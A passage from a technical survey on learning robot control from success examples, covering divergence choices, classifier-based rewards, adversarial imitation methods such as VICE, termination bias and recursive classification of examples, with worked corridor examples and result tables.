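| Maximise success | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Reverse KL, smoothed | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
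| Total variation | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| Forward KL | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein, in steps | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

When B is nearby, the choice of measure hardly matters. Most of the loss comes from matching the examples, whichever measure is used, and all the measures except the smoothed reverse KL are within two percentage points of each other. When B is far away, discounted success ranges from 0.09 to 0.90. The Wasserstein result follows from the definition, odd as it looks. Half of the target distribution is thirty steps away, at B, and moving probability that far adds a lot to the Wasserstein distance. A learner that heads for B reduces that distance even before it arrives.

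Whether the reverse KL chooses one success and ignores the rest, as it is reputed to do, depends here on the smoothing. When B is three steps away, h is only 0.53 with a target probability of 0.01 in the states outside the goals, and 0.87 with a probability of one in a million. As in the corridor, a smaller probability gives more weight to success. In the limit as it approaches zero, the learner always heads for A.

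If either goal will do, the user wants the robot to choose the easier one, and covering both wastes effort. But covering both protects against mislabelled examples. Suppose that either A or B turns out to be a mistake. The policy that always goes to A scores 0.90 if B was the mistake and 0 if A was, while the forward KL policy scores 0.45 and 0.36. If the two mistakes are equally likely, always going to A is still slightly better on average, at 0.45 against 0.41, so covering both is for users who can't accept a total failure. It also suits someone who wants varied behaviour for its own sake, such as a designer who wants to see every way of finishing a task. But a user who needs two shelves filled should supply pictures with both shelves full, rather than rely on a divergence to make the robot alternate.

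### When the policy cannot represent both options

The policy in the two-goal example can split its attempts cleanly between the goals. Ke and colleagues studied what happens when a policy can't. In their example, a driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Each route is a mode, a separate peak in the distribution of demonstrations. If the learner's policy is a single bell curve over steering angles, behaviour cloning centres the curve between the two modes and drives into the obstacle. They show that behaviour cloning minimises the forward KL between the expert's and the learner's trajectories. This measure is infinite if the expert does something the learner never does, but it has no separate penalty for doing things the expert never does.

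The first test used a problem small enough to compute every divergence exactly. It has one state and three actions, a, b and c. The expert chooses a or b with equal probability and never c. The learner can choose always a, always b, or a mixture that takes a and b with probability ε each and c the rest of the time. Minimising the reverse KL selected a policy that always takes one of the expert's two actions, while minimising the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence selected the mixture.

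The forward KL is infinite for "always a", which never takes b, but for the mixture it is log(0.5/ε), which is finite for any positive ε. With ε = 0.05, minimising the forward KL therefore selects a policy that takes the forbidden action 90% of the time. The reverse KL is log 2 for "always a" and infinite for the mixture, unless ε is exactly 0.5, in which case the mixture never takes c. Minimising Jensen–Shannon selects a single mode when ε is below 0.25 and the mixture when ε is above it. In a second test, on a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre, minimising the reverse KL again selected a route round one side, while minimising the forward KL or Jensen–Shannon selected a policy that interpolates between the two sides.

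*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) prefers the reverse KL for the same reason, accepting less variety than the expert shows in exchange for safer behaviour. The argument is convincing for a restricted policy but weaker for one that can represent several modes. Such a policy can go left or right without ever going straight ahead, so minimising the forward KL does not push it towards the crash.

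The larger experiments of Ke and colleagues don't settle whether the reverse KL works better than Jensen–Shannon. They used six simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The reverse KL reached higher rewards on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the two were similar on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker2d. But the experts were trained policies with a single mode, so the experiments did not test the advantage that the paper argues for. Both methods also got stuck until the researchers mixed the true reward, which a user with only examples doesn't have, into the training signal with a weight of 0.2. Ke and colleagues add that estimating the reverse KL may take exponentially many samples, because the function the discriminator has to learn is unbounded.

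### Imitation by optimal transport

Computing the Wasserstein distance exactly is slow, because the work grows as N³ log N for N samples on each side. The usual shortcut is the Sinkhorn algorithm, which requires the transport plan to be somewhat spread out but needs only about N² operations per iteration. Zhu and colleagues warn that too much spreading obscures the geometry and too little makes the computation fragile.

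Papagiannis and Li (2020), in *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, built an imitation method on the Sinkhorn distance. After each attempt, the algorithm pairs the learner's trajectory with a randomly chosen expert trajectory and computes a transport plan between their states and actions. The reward for each of the learner's steps is minus the cost of transporting that step to the expert's under this plan. The cost between two steps is one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, which a neural network produces. Training alternates between updating this network to increase the distance between the learner and the expert and updating the policy to reduce it.

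They tested the method on five MuJoCo bodies with between 2 and 32 expert trajectories, keeping only every twentieth step. The baselines were behaviour cloning, Ho and Ermon's method (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which minimises the reverse KL. The table gives the average true reward for some of the settings. The "fixed cost" column comes from a separate test in which they removed the feature network and applied the cosine cost directly to the states and actions.

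| Task and number of trajectories | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | AIRL | Sinkhorn | Sinkhorn, fixed cost | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 | 391 | 3,341 | 3,353 | 3,377 | 265 | 3,355 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | −61 | 765 | 4,468 | 4,665 | −1,644 | 4,727 |
| Ant, 2 | 845 | 3,444 | 5,191 | 4,982 | 1,482 | 5,063 |
| Humanoid, 16 | 2,101 | 496 | 4,396 | 6,380 | 505 | 6,303 |
| Humanoid, 32 | 4,808 | 6,253 | 1,885 | 5,593 | 335 | 6,303 |

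Sinkhorn imitation is competitive, and with 16 trajectories on Humanoid it is far ahead. With 32 trajectories, GAIL overtakes it and AIRL does worse than it did with 16, so the ranking is not stable. Papagiannis and Li reported the best result for each experiment over six learning rates and three network output sizes, which may overstate their method's performance.

The fixed-cost column is the most informative one. Without the learned features, the method fails on all five bodies. On Hopper with two trajectories, the fixed-cost learner ended up closer to the expert than the full method did, as measured by the fixed cosine cost (0.036 against 0.073), but it earned less than a tenth of the reward. The fixed cosine cost was therefore a poor guide to how well the learner hopped. The theoretical case for optimal transport assumes a meaningful distance between states. Papagiannis and Li had to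 learn that distance adversarially, which brings back much of the difficulty that optimal transport was meant to avoid.

Treating a trajectory as what Zhu and colleagues call a bag of states also discards the order of the states, but this doesn't matter for success examples, which have no order. Zhu and colleagues also describe partial transport, which moves only a chosen fraction of the probability and so can ignore examples that are hard to match. In the two-goal problem, moving half of the probability would have zero transport cost for any h, since the learner always spends at least half of its time at goals that the examples contain. The user's proportions would then no longer matter, but neither would the difference between an easy goal and a hard one.

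### Whether the choice matters in practice

In *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026) changed the divergence and kept the rest of the method the same, though they tested it on images rather than robots. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over many steps, and they trained policies that adjust the process at each step, for instance by adding noise. The target is a distribution over states, made of real images and noisy copies of them, with no expert actions. The test measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that look real, and recall, roughly how much of the variety among real images the generated ones cover.

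In all eight combinations of dataset and type of adjustment, the forward KL gave higher recall, by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. The reverse KL gave higher precision in six, by up to 1.4 points, and tied in two. Total variation, squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon were also tested on one of the eight, and gave competitive image quality without a strong tendency towards either recall or precision. The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small. These policies only steer a model that already produces good images, so learner and target overlap from the start, whereas a robot that has never opened a drawer starts with much less overlap.

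Research on language models, where a policy chooses the next word or word fragment, is divided on whether the forward or reverse KL works better. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses a family of divergences that runs continuously from the forward to the reverse KL, which lets a user trade diversity against precision. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes models' collapse onto a few kinds of answer to the reverse KL, and cites 2025 work in which the forward KL or Jensen–Shannon improved accuracy both on the first attempt and over several attempts. It also encounters the corridor's problem, since the reverse KL to a target that contains only correct answers is infinite for every standard language model, which gives every answer some probability. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), however, found that the reverse KL worked better than the forward KL for keeping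 a small model close to its starting point during training on mathematics, probably because the forward KL kept the model's choices more random than the task needed.

The reverse KL's preference for a few modes is also conditional. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that when a student model learns to imitate a teacher whose distribution is nearly flat, the reverse KL becomes equivalent to the forward KL and makes the student more random instead of less. In its experiments with large language models, however, this reversal did not appear on average.

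On control tasks, Chirra and colleagues compared methods that differed only in the function that turns the density ratio into a reward. They gave each method ten demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth step, and averaged the results over 16 random seeds. The forward KL function did poorly on both simulated robots and MinAtar, a set of small arcade games. The reverse KL function did slightly better than the Jensen–Shannon one on the robots but poorly on the games.

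Chirra and colleagues trace this large effect to the rewards, not to covering or choosing modes. The forward KL's reward can fall without limit, which destabilises training. The reverse KL's reward is mostly negative, so an agent in an arcade game earns a higher total reward by ending the game early. They also had a language model search through 200 candidate reward functions on one of the games. The best one, which does not correspond to any valid f-divergence, matched the expert more closely on that game than any of the standard functions, cutting the Wasserstein distance by 20% relative to Jensen–Shannon. It also had the best average results on the other tasks.

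The choice of divergence is only one of the things that affect performance. When they used Jensen–Shannon throughout, their average score on three arcade games (where 1 is the expert's level) still ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, depending on how they regularised the discriminator.

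## Success classifiers used as rewards

The divergences in the previous section all depend on the density ratio x(s) = q(s)/d(s), but a learner has only samples from q (the user's success examples) and from d (the states it has visited). A classifier that tells the two sets apart provides an estimate of the ratio, and most methods turn the classifier's output into a reward.

### Reading the density ratio off a classifier

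A discriminator D(s) outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes it towards 1 on success examples and towards 0 on the learner's states by maximising

E_q[ log D(s) ] + E_d[ log(1 − D(s)) ]

A single state contributes q(s) log D(s) + d(s) log(1 − D(s)). Setting the derivative with respect to D(s) to zero gives

D(s) = q(s) / (q(s) + d(s)), and hence x(s) = D(s) / (1 − D(s))

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) estimates the ratio this way, and Chirra and colleagues call it the most common approach. An output of 0.9 means the state is nine times as common among the examples as in the learner's experience, not that the task is 90% likely to be complete. In the three-state corridor, a learner that advances or waits with equal probability spends 0.67 of its discounted time in G, so the best possible discriminator outputs 1/(1 + 0.67) = 0.60 there, even though the task is certain to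 be complete in G.

The formula assumes that training draws the same number of states from each set. If it draws twice as many from the learner, the estimated ratio is half the true ratio at every state.

Adversarial imitation originally compared state-action pairs, but success examples contain no actions. Sun and Ma (2019), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations*, justify leaving the actions out. If the reward depends only on the state, the discriminator D(s, a) can be replaced by D(s), and the action probabilities then sum to one and drop out of the objective. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* adds that the discriminator can compare chosen features instead of the whole state, which lets the user leave out irrelevant details.

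### From ratio to reward

To reduce a divergence, the learner should spend more time where extra time reduces it fastest. If d(s) rises slightly, D_f = Σ d(s) f(q(s)/d(s)) changes at the rate

h_f(x) = f(x) − x f′(x)

so −h_f(x) can serve as the reward. Its slope is x f″(x), which is never negative for a convex f. A state therefore never earns less for being more common in the target. The first five rows of the table give this reward for different divergences, leaving out constants. The last three are other functions that Chirra and colleagues tested.

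| | Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log x | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + x) = −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Forward KL | x | 0.11 | 1 | 9 |
| Squared Hellinger | √x | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Total variation | 1 if x > 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forward KL, as tested | −x log x | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 |
| "GAIL-heuristic" | log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
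| Found by automated search | D · x²/(1 + x²) | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

The worst-case argument about the user's habits led to the squared Hellinger reward. Total variation turns the discriminator into a yes-or-no detector with a threshold of 0.5. In the corridor, applying this threshold to a perfect discriminator gives the true reward, which is 1 in G and 0 elsewhere.

The tested version of the forward KL uses −f(x) as the reward, ignoring the fact that x falls as the learner spends more time in the state. For the reverse KL, this shortcut changes the reward only by a constant. For the forward KL, it reverses the sign of the reward in states that are more common in the target than in the learner's experience, because −x log x is negative there. In the corridor, G would be the only state with a negative reward, so the learner would maximise its reward by never going there. Chirra and colleagues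 attribute this reward's poor results in imitation to its lack of a lower bound, but with success examples the sign would be a more basic problem.

### The adversarial loop

Since d changes whenever the policy does, the discriminator has to keep up. Adversarial methods repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train the discriminator to separate the success examples from those states.
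3. Compute a reward for each visited state from the discriminator's output, and update the policy by reinforcement learning.

With the Jensen–Shannon reward, the corridor learner that advances half the time receives log(1 + 1/0.67) = 0.91 for each step in G and nothing elsewhere. Reinforcement learning makes it advance more often. Once it always advances, the discriminator's output in G drops from 0.60 to 0.55 and the reward from 0.91 to 0.80. The reward for each step in G falls as the learner improves, so the average reward is a poor measure of progress.

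As before, a perfect discriminator gives no guidance to a learner that has never reached G. Much of the guidance in these methods arises because real networks are imprecise and give intermediate outputs to states that partly resemble the examples.

The reward function that Chirra and colleagues found by automated search addresses another weakness of the loop. During training on one arcade game, most values of log x lay between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2, which they associate with near-random behaviour. At −2, the Jensen–Shannon reward is 0.13, while the discovered function gives 0.002. They suggest that rewarding near-random behaviour makes the training signal noisier. A second search on the same game produced similarly shaped functions, and the discovered function was also among the top five in a search on a different game. It outperformed the Jensen–Shannon reward under three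 of five ways of regularising the discriminator and did worse under the other two.

Those experiments used expert demonstrations, which include the intermediate states leading to success. With success examples, nearly every intermediate state has a low ratio, so a function that gives almost no reward for low ratios would remove the guidance along with the noise.

### Keeping the reward

If the learner matches the target, the latest discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere, so a reward taken from it can't be used to train a second policy. Ni and colleagues instead keep a separate reward function r_θ(s), with parameters θ, and adjust it until the policy trained on it has the target state distribution.

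They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which pays the agent a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its actions random. This makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to its probability under the dynamics times exp(total reward/α). From this they derive how the divergence responds to the reward parameters:

∇_θ D_f = (1/(αT)) · cov( Σ_t h_f(x(s_t)), Σ_t ∇_θ r_θ(s_t) )

T is the number of steps, and the covariance is taken over the learner's trajectories. If θ contains one number for each state, the second sum counts the visits to each state. When trajectories that visit a state tend to have high density ratios, the covariance is negative and gradient descent raises that state's reward. A state on the way to success can therefore gain reward even though no example contains it.

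Each round trains a policy on the current reward, collects trajectories, fits a discriminator to estimate x, and takes one gradient step on θ. When the learner matches the target, x is 1 everywhere, so the first sum is the same for every trajectory and the covariance is zero. The reward then stops changing and keeps the shape it has learned.

With a single expert trajectory, the forward KL version reached 82% to 94% of the expert's return on four simulated bodies, while an adversarial method that minimises the reverse KL reached 49% to 94%. Ni and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on the learned rewards. Averaged over three divergences, these policies reached 82% to 102% of the expert's return.

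They also used the reward to train a policy for an ant-like body with two of its legs shrunk and disabled. This policy scored 141, while a policy copied from the intact ant scored −30. Training on a reward from an older inverse reinforcement learning method gave a score of 146, and training on the true reward gave 316. Since the older method did about as well as f-IRL, the benefit came from having a reusable reward rather than from f-IRL's particular way of finding one.

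Success examples are harder for this method to use. No policy in the corridor can match the target, so the covariance never reaches zero, and the reward for G keeps growing as long as training continues. In high-dimensional tasks, Ni and colleagues found that the gradient gave little guidance when the learner was far from the expert. They fixed this by mixing expert trajectories into the covariance, but a user who has only pictures of the outcome cannot provide those trajectories.

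### Events in place of rewards

Fu and colleagues interpret the classifier's output more directly in their method, VICE. A hidden variable e_t records whether an event, such as the drawer being open, happens at step t, and the reward is log p(e_t = 1 | s_t, a_t). Adding these log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward favours trajectories on which the event happens at every step. This is the ALL query introduced earlier, as opposed to AT (one chosen step) and ANY (at least once).

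For example, a robot might make two attempts of three steps each. In the first, it reaches the goal at the last step, and the event probabilities are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99. In the second, it stays in an ambiguous state, and the probability is 0.5 at every step.

| | Reaches the goal at the end | Loiters |
|---|---|---|
| ALL: probability that the event happens at every step | 0.0001 | 0.125 |
| ANY: probability that it happens at least once | 0.99 | 0.875 |

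ALL penalises the steps before success, so it strongly favours loitering. ANY does not penalise those steps, so it suits a task such as "reach the goal once". The value function for ANY follows from the fact that the event either happens now, or does not and has to happen later.

Q(s, a) = log( p(e=1 | s, a) + p(e=0 | s, a) · E[ exp V(s′) ] )

In a test with hand-written event probabilities, a robot arm had to throw a block to a target. The block's average distance from the target was about the same under the ANY query (0.61) and the ALL query (0.59), but its closest approach was 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL. In a similar test with a running robot, the reported closest approach under ALL is 2.01 and the reported average distance is 1.33. These figures cannot both be right, because the closest distance cannot be larger than the average.

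When nobody can write the event probabilities, VICE learns them from success examples through the adversarial loop. Its discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / ( p_θ(s, a) + π(a | s) )

The learner can compute π(a | s), the probability its policy gives to the action, so the network only has to learn p_θ. The reward log D − log(1 − D) equals log p_θ − log π, and the −log π term keeps the policy's actions random.

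Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier, which they trained once to separate success states from states visited by a random policy. They also trained an agent on the true reward, which is 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside. The table shows the final distance to the goal under the ALL query, averaged over five trials.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
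|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: crawl to a point 3 m away | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher: push a cylinder to a goal, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Maze: steer a point to a goal, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant ended up about as far from the goal as it started, and under the ANY query it finished farther away, at a distance of 3.93. With VICE, it got close to the goal under both queries.

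VICE also outperformed the true reward on the two harder tasks. A binary reward gives the agent no guidance until it enters the goal region, whereas the learned probabilities rise as it gets closer. The variation between trials supports this explanation. On the ant task, the standard deviation was 1.35 with the true reward and 0.32 with VICE. The true reward did better in the maze, which is easier to explore.

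### When the policy exploits the classifier

The fixed classifier failed because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, including states unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) argue in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that preventing this would require negative examples covering the whole state space, which nobody can collect in advance. VICE instead uses the states the policy visits as negatives. If the policy reaches a state that the classifier mistakes for a success, that state enters the next round of training with the label 0.

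Singh and colleagues add a second remedy. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the user the state that the classifier has scored highest since the last question and asks whether it is a success. They found that this worked better than asking about the most uncertain cases, as active learning often does. A policy that seeks high scores exploits false positives, which are among the high-scoring states.

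The experiments compared the questions alone (RAQ), VICE alone and the combination, VICE-RAQ. To be practical on a real robot, VICE reused old experience instead of discarding it after each update, and filled in the actions missing from the user's pictures by sampling them from the current policy. The classifier was also trained on blends of pairs of images, with their labels blended to match, which makes its output change more gradually between failure and success.

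The robot saw only camera images. The user provided 80 success examples for each task and answered 25 to 75 questions. Training took 90 minutes to 4 hours. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

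Ten trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but the fixed classifier's three scores of zero are hard to attribute to chance. The questions take very little of the user's time, because the robot asked about only one in every 250 to 500 states it recorded. However, they change the problem, since the user has to be present during training to judge the robot's attempts, as well as supply a set of pictures.

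The bookshelf task also shows that a classifier, unlike a single goal image, can represent a goal with several acceptable outcomes. The shelf had several empty slots, and the examples showed books in more than one of them. The robot usually chose the slot nearest to where it started.

### Successes labelled as failures

VICE labels every state that the policy visits as a negative, so once the robot starts to succeed, its successes are labelled as failures too. With a perfect discriminator this does limited damage, because the output in G falls towards 0.5 but stays above the output in states that never appear among the examples. A real network can instead learn to recognise the user's particular pictures, for instance by their lighting, and score the robot's successes near 0.

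Positive-unlabelled learning, which gives *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) its name, treats the learner's states as a mixture of successes and failures instead of as negatives. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. The loss on the failures, which nobody has labelled, equals the loss on the whole mixture minus the part due to successes, and the examples allow an estimate of that part. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) writes the resulting loss for a reward model R as

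η E_q[ −log R(s) ] + E_d[ −log(1 − R(s)) ] − η E_q[ −log(1 − R(s)) ]

Collecting the terms for one state shows what this loss teaches. They are −η q(s) log R(s) − (d(s) − η q(s)) log(1 − R(s)), with a minimum at

R(s) = η q(s)/d(s)

This is the reward derived earlier from Bayes' rule and the assumption that the user's state visits match the dataset's, with η in place of p_U(success). In the corridor, a learner that always advances has η = 0.81, so R(G) = 0.81 × 1/0.81 = 1. The ordinary discriminator outputs 0.55 for G.

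The correction requires η, which is unobserved and changes as the learner improves. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* sets it to 0.5 throughout. For the corridor learner that always advances, this gives R(G) = 0.62. For one that spends a tenth of its time in G, the formula gives 5, which is not a probability. The coefficient d(s) − η q(s) is then negative, so the loss falls without limit as R(G) approaches 1. An implementation therefore has to cap the loss or the output. Early in training, when real successes are rare, overestimating η is more dangerous than underestimating it, because an uncapped loss then pushes the network towards extreme outputs.

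### Rewards that depend on when the episode ends

The third failure comes from an implicit bias in the reward functions of adversarial imitation, which appears when episodes can end early, however accurate the classifier is. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out this bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* and note that it can help in some environments and hurt in others.

Suppose an episode ends as soon as the task is complete. The Jensen–Shannon reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that hovers just short of success, where D is 0.4, earns 0.51 at every step, for a total of 5.1. Finishing the task, where D is 0.9, earns 2.3 once and then nothing, so the robot does better by never finishing. The reward log D is always negative, so the robot gains by ending the episode as soon as it can, even by falling over. The arcade-game results of Chirra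 and colleagues probably reflect this.

Adding a constant to the reward makes no difference if every episode has the same length, but if episodes can vary in length, it changes the incentive to end them early. An imbalance between positives and negatives in the discriminator's training data has the same effect. Drawing twice as many learner states as examples lowers the reward, log x, by 0.69 at every step, which makes ending early more attractive.

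One remedy is to treat the end of an episode as an absorbing state that continues to give a reward. If that state gives 2.3 per step, finishing is worth 23 and hovering is still worth 5.1. Another is to run every episode for a fixed number of steps. Chirra and colleagues did this for their simulated robots but not for the arcade games, because it made performance much worse there. Kostrikov and colleagues designed their reward to avoid the bias, so the same algorithm works without being adjusted for each task. Their method also reused old experience, which reduced the number of interactions by a factor of ten on average.

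### Frozen classifiers in current robots

Despite this history, several robot systems from 2026 use a classifier that stays fixed during training. *PAKT*, the assembly system with a classifier threshold of 0.85, trains a separate classifier for each task. An operator steers the robot through short trials and holds down a button while the task is complete. Images recorded with the button down become positive examples (about 1,500 per task), and the rest become negatives (about 3,000). The operator deliberately includes near misses, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted or touches the wrong slot. Only a small part of the network needs training, because the image-processing layers come from an existing model.

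The method follows HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which *PAKT* also uses as its baseline. In both, the robot starts from demonstrations (20 per task in *PAKT*), and a person takes over when it goes wrong. The final *PAKT* policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts, against 85% to 100% for the HIL-SERL baseline. *PAKT* changed the robot's controller and how the operator guides the robot but used the same kind of reward, so the comparison does not show how much the classifier contributed.

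The frozen classifiers in the earlier experiments failed when they were trained on negatives from a random policy or on very few labelled failures. Here the negatives include the near misses that a policy is most likely to produce, and the demonstrations and corrections keep the robot close to the situations in the training images. These two factors probably explain why the classifier works here, although no experiment has separated their effects. This approach takes much more human work than collecting pictures of finished tasks.

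Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Dream to Remember*, train robots inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. A frozen classifier for each task takes the world model's internal state as input and gives a reward of 1 when it predicts success. The policy can exploit errors in either model, so an extra loss term keeps the robot's actions close to those of the original policy. The method raised average success on eight simulated tasks from 63.7% to 74.8% without further practice in the environment.

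Each imagined attempt ends once the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.90, to stop the policy from collecting rewards after it has finished. But the classifier chooses between two classes, so it predicts success at any confidence above 0.5. In principle, a policy could earn more by staying in states scored between 0.5 and 0.90 than by finishing, which is the hovering problem again.

*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier only for the last part of the task. Its main reward is the negative distance, in a learned representation, between the current scene and the final scenes of demonstration videos. Some scenes are close to the goal by this measure without being successes, so the classifier, trained on the last frames of each video, adds a bonus when its score passes a threshold. The distance guides the robot towards the goal, so the imprecise classifier only has to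 detect whether the robot has arrived.

A newer approach replaces the classifier for each task with one large model that scores many tasks. *Robometer* (2026) uses such models to reward a robot and to decide when an episode should end. It reports that a rival model, RoboReward, often gave the highest score in cluttered scenes when the robot handled the wrong object. *Robometer* also makes deliberate use of the termination bias by adding a penalty for every step before success, so that the robot benefits from finishing even if the model's scores are poor.

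Policies can still exploit general reward models. *CriticHack* (2026) trained policies to open a particular drawer, starting from one that succeeded 17.2% of the time and acted on the wrong object 14.1% of the time. Successes and wrong-object failures both rose in all five training runs with Robometer as the reward and in three runs with RoboReward. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged. The Robometer policies had not moved unusually far from the starting policy, so keeping a policy close to its starting point, as Tharwat and colleagues do, may not be enough to prevent exploitation.

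Such errors can also affect later training, because attempts that a robot's own detector wrongly marks as successful can enter later training sets as positive examples. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies these attempts. In simulation, a second detector could identify some of them from the robot's joint measurements, but it relied on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, which are too small for a real robot's sensors to detect.

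## Learning a value function directly from examples

When a success classifier is used as a reward, its scores serve only to train the value function that the agent uses to choose its actions. Eysenbach and colleagues designed recursive classification of examples (RCE) to learn the value function directly from the examples, without a reward model.

A success classifier estimates whether the task is complete in state s, whereas RCE's classifier C(s, a) estimates whether the task will be complete in the future if the agent takes action a in s and then follows its current policy. Training C with ordinary supervised learning would require a record of which states and actions led to success, which isn't available. Eysenbach explains that the missing labels can be filled in using the next state, because if that state is likely to lead to success, so is the current one.

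### The derivation in three steps

Let F(s, a) be the discounted probability of future success after taking a in s:

F(s, a) = (1−γ) E[ Σ γ^t p(success | s_t) | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ]

Averaged over starting states and first actions, F is the objective J of example-based control. To estimate it, train C to separate state-action pairs that lead to success from pairs drawn at random from the dataset. Give the successful pairs a weight of P, the overall probability of future success, and the random pairs a weight of 1. The classifier then maximises

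P · E[ log C(s, a) | future success ] + E_ρ[ log(1 − C(s, a)) ]

where E_ρ is the average over the dataset. With these weights, the odds of the best possible classifier are exactly the quantity the agent needs:

C(s, a) / (1 − C(s, a)) = F(s, a)

The learner has no sample of the pairs that lead to success, so it can't estimate the average over them directly. Three steps eliminate this average.

**Step 1: rewrite the average with Bayes' rule.** P times the probability of a pair given future success equals F(s, a) times the probability of that pair in the dataset. The objective becomes

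E_ρ[ F(s, a) log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a)) ]

P has dropped out, so the learner never has to estimate it.

**Step 2: split success into now and later.** With s′ for the next state and a′ for the action that the policy would choose there,

F(s, a) = (1−γ) p(success | s) + γ E[ F(s′, a′) ]

**Step 3: replace the unknowns with data and predictions.** For F(s′, a′), use the classifier's own odds at the next step, w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′)). For p(success | s), use the assumption that the user visited what the dataset visits, which gives c · q(s)/ρ(s) with c = p_U(success). Averaging over the dataset multiplies this by ρ(s), the denominator cancels, and what remains is an average over the success examples:

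E_ρ[ p(success | s) log C(s, a) ] = c · E_q[ log C(s, a) ]

The objective in the main text of the paper, which omits c, is

(1−γ) E_q[ log C(s, a) ] + E_ρ[ γ w log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a)) ]

| Term | Data | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|
| Success: (1−γ) log C | Success examples | Pushes it towards 1 |
| Bootstrapping: γ w log C | Transitions in the dataset | Pushes it towards 1, more strongly if the next step looks promising |
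| Negative: log(1 − C) | Transitions in the dataset | Pushes it towards 0 |

Bootstrapping, the standard way to learn a value function, means training a prediction on a later prediction. The discriminators used in adversarial imitation have counterparts of the success and negative terms but not of the bootstrapping term. Without that term, C would only recognise success states, because a high output in one state would not raise the outputs in the states that lead there.

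Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with c restored, gives a Bellman equation, the rule that ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

C(s, a) / (1 − C(s, a)) = (1−γ) p(success | s) + γ E[ C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation, with the odds in place of Q and (1−γ) p(success | s) in place of the reward. The learner never computes that reward, which enters only through the examples.

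### The algorithm

RCE repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and add the new transitions to the dataset.
2. Draw a batch of success examples, and choose an action for each with the current policy.
3. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, s′), and choose a next action a′ for each with the current policy.
4. Compute w from the classifier's output for (s′, a′).
5. Train C towards 1 on the examples, with weight 1−γ, and towards γw/(1+γw) on the transitions, with weight 1+γw.
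6. Adjust the policy to prefer actions with a higher C.

The target γw/(1+γw) combines the bootstrapping and negative terms into one label. Adapting an existing actor-critic program, which trains a value network and a policy together, only requires changing the value network's loss and supplying the examples.

### RCE in the corridor

In the three-state corridor, suppose the task is certainly complete in G, the policy always advances and γ is 0.9. The odds x in G satisfy x = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9x, so x = 1. The odds are 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 in state 1 and 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 in state 0. These are the same figures the objective gave earlier. The table also shows the case where the agent waits once before advancing.

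| | State 0 | State 1 | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| C | 0.448 | 0.474 | 0.5 |
| C for waiting once first | 0.422 | 0.448 | 0.5 |

C never exceeds 0.5 here, even where success is certain, because the odds are a probability and cannot exceed 1. The policy depends only on how the actions compare, and advancing has a higher C than waiting in each of the first two states.

A learner that starts with odds of zero everywhere fills in these values backwards from G. After one sweep through all the states, only G has a positive value, 0.1. The second sweep gives state 1 a value of 0.09, and the third gives state 0 a value of 0.081. Further sweeps raise all three to the figures in the table.

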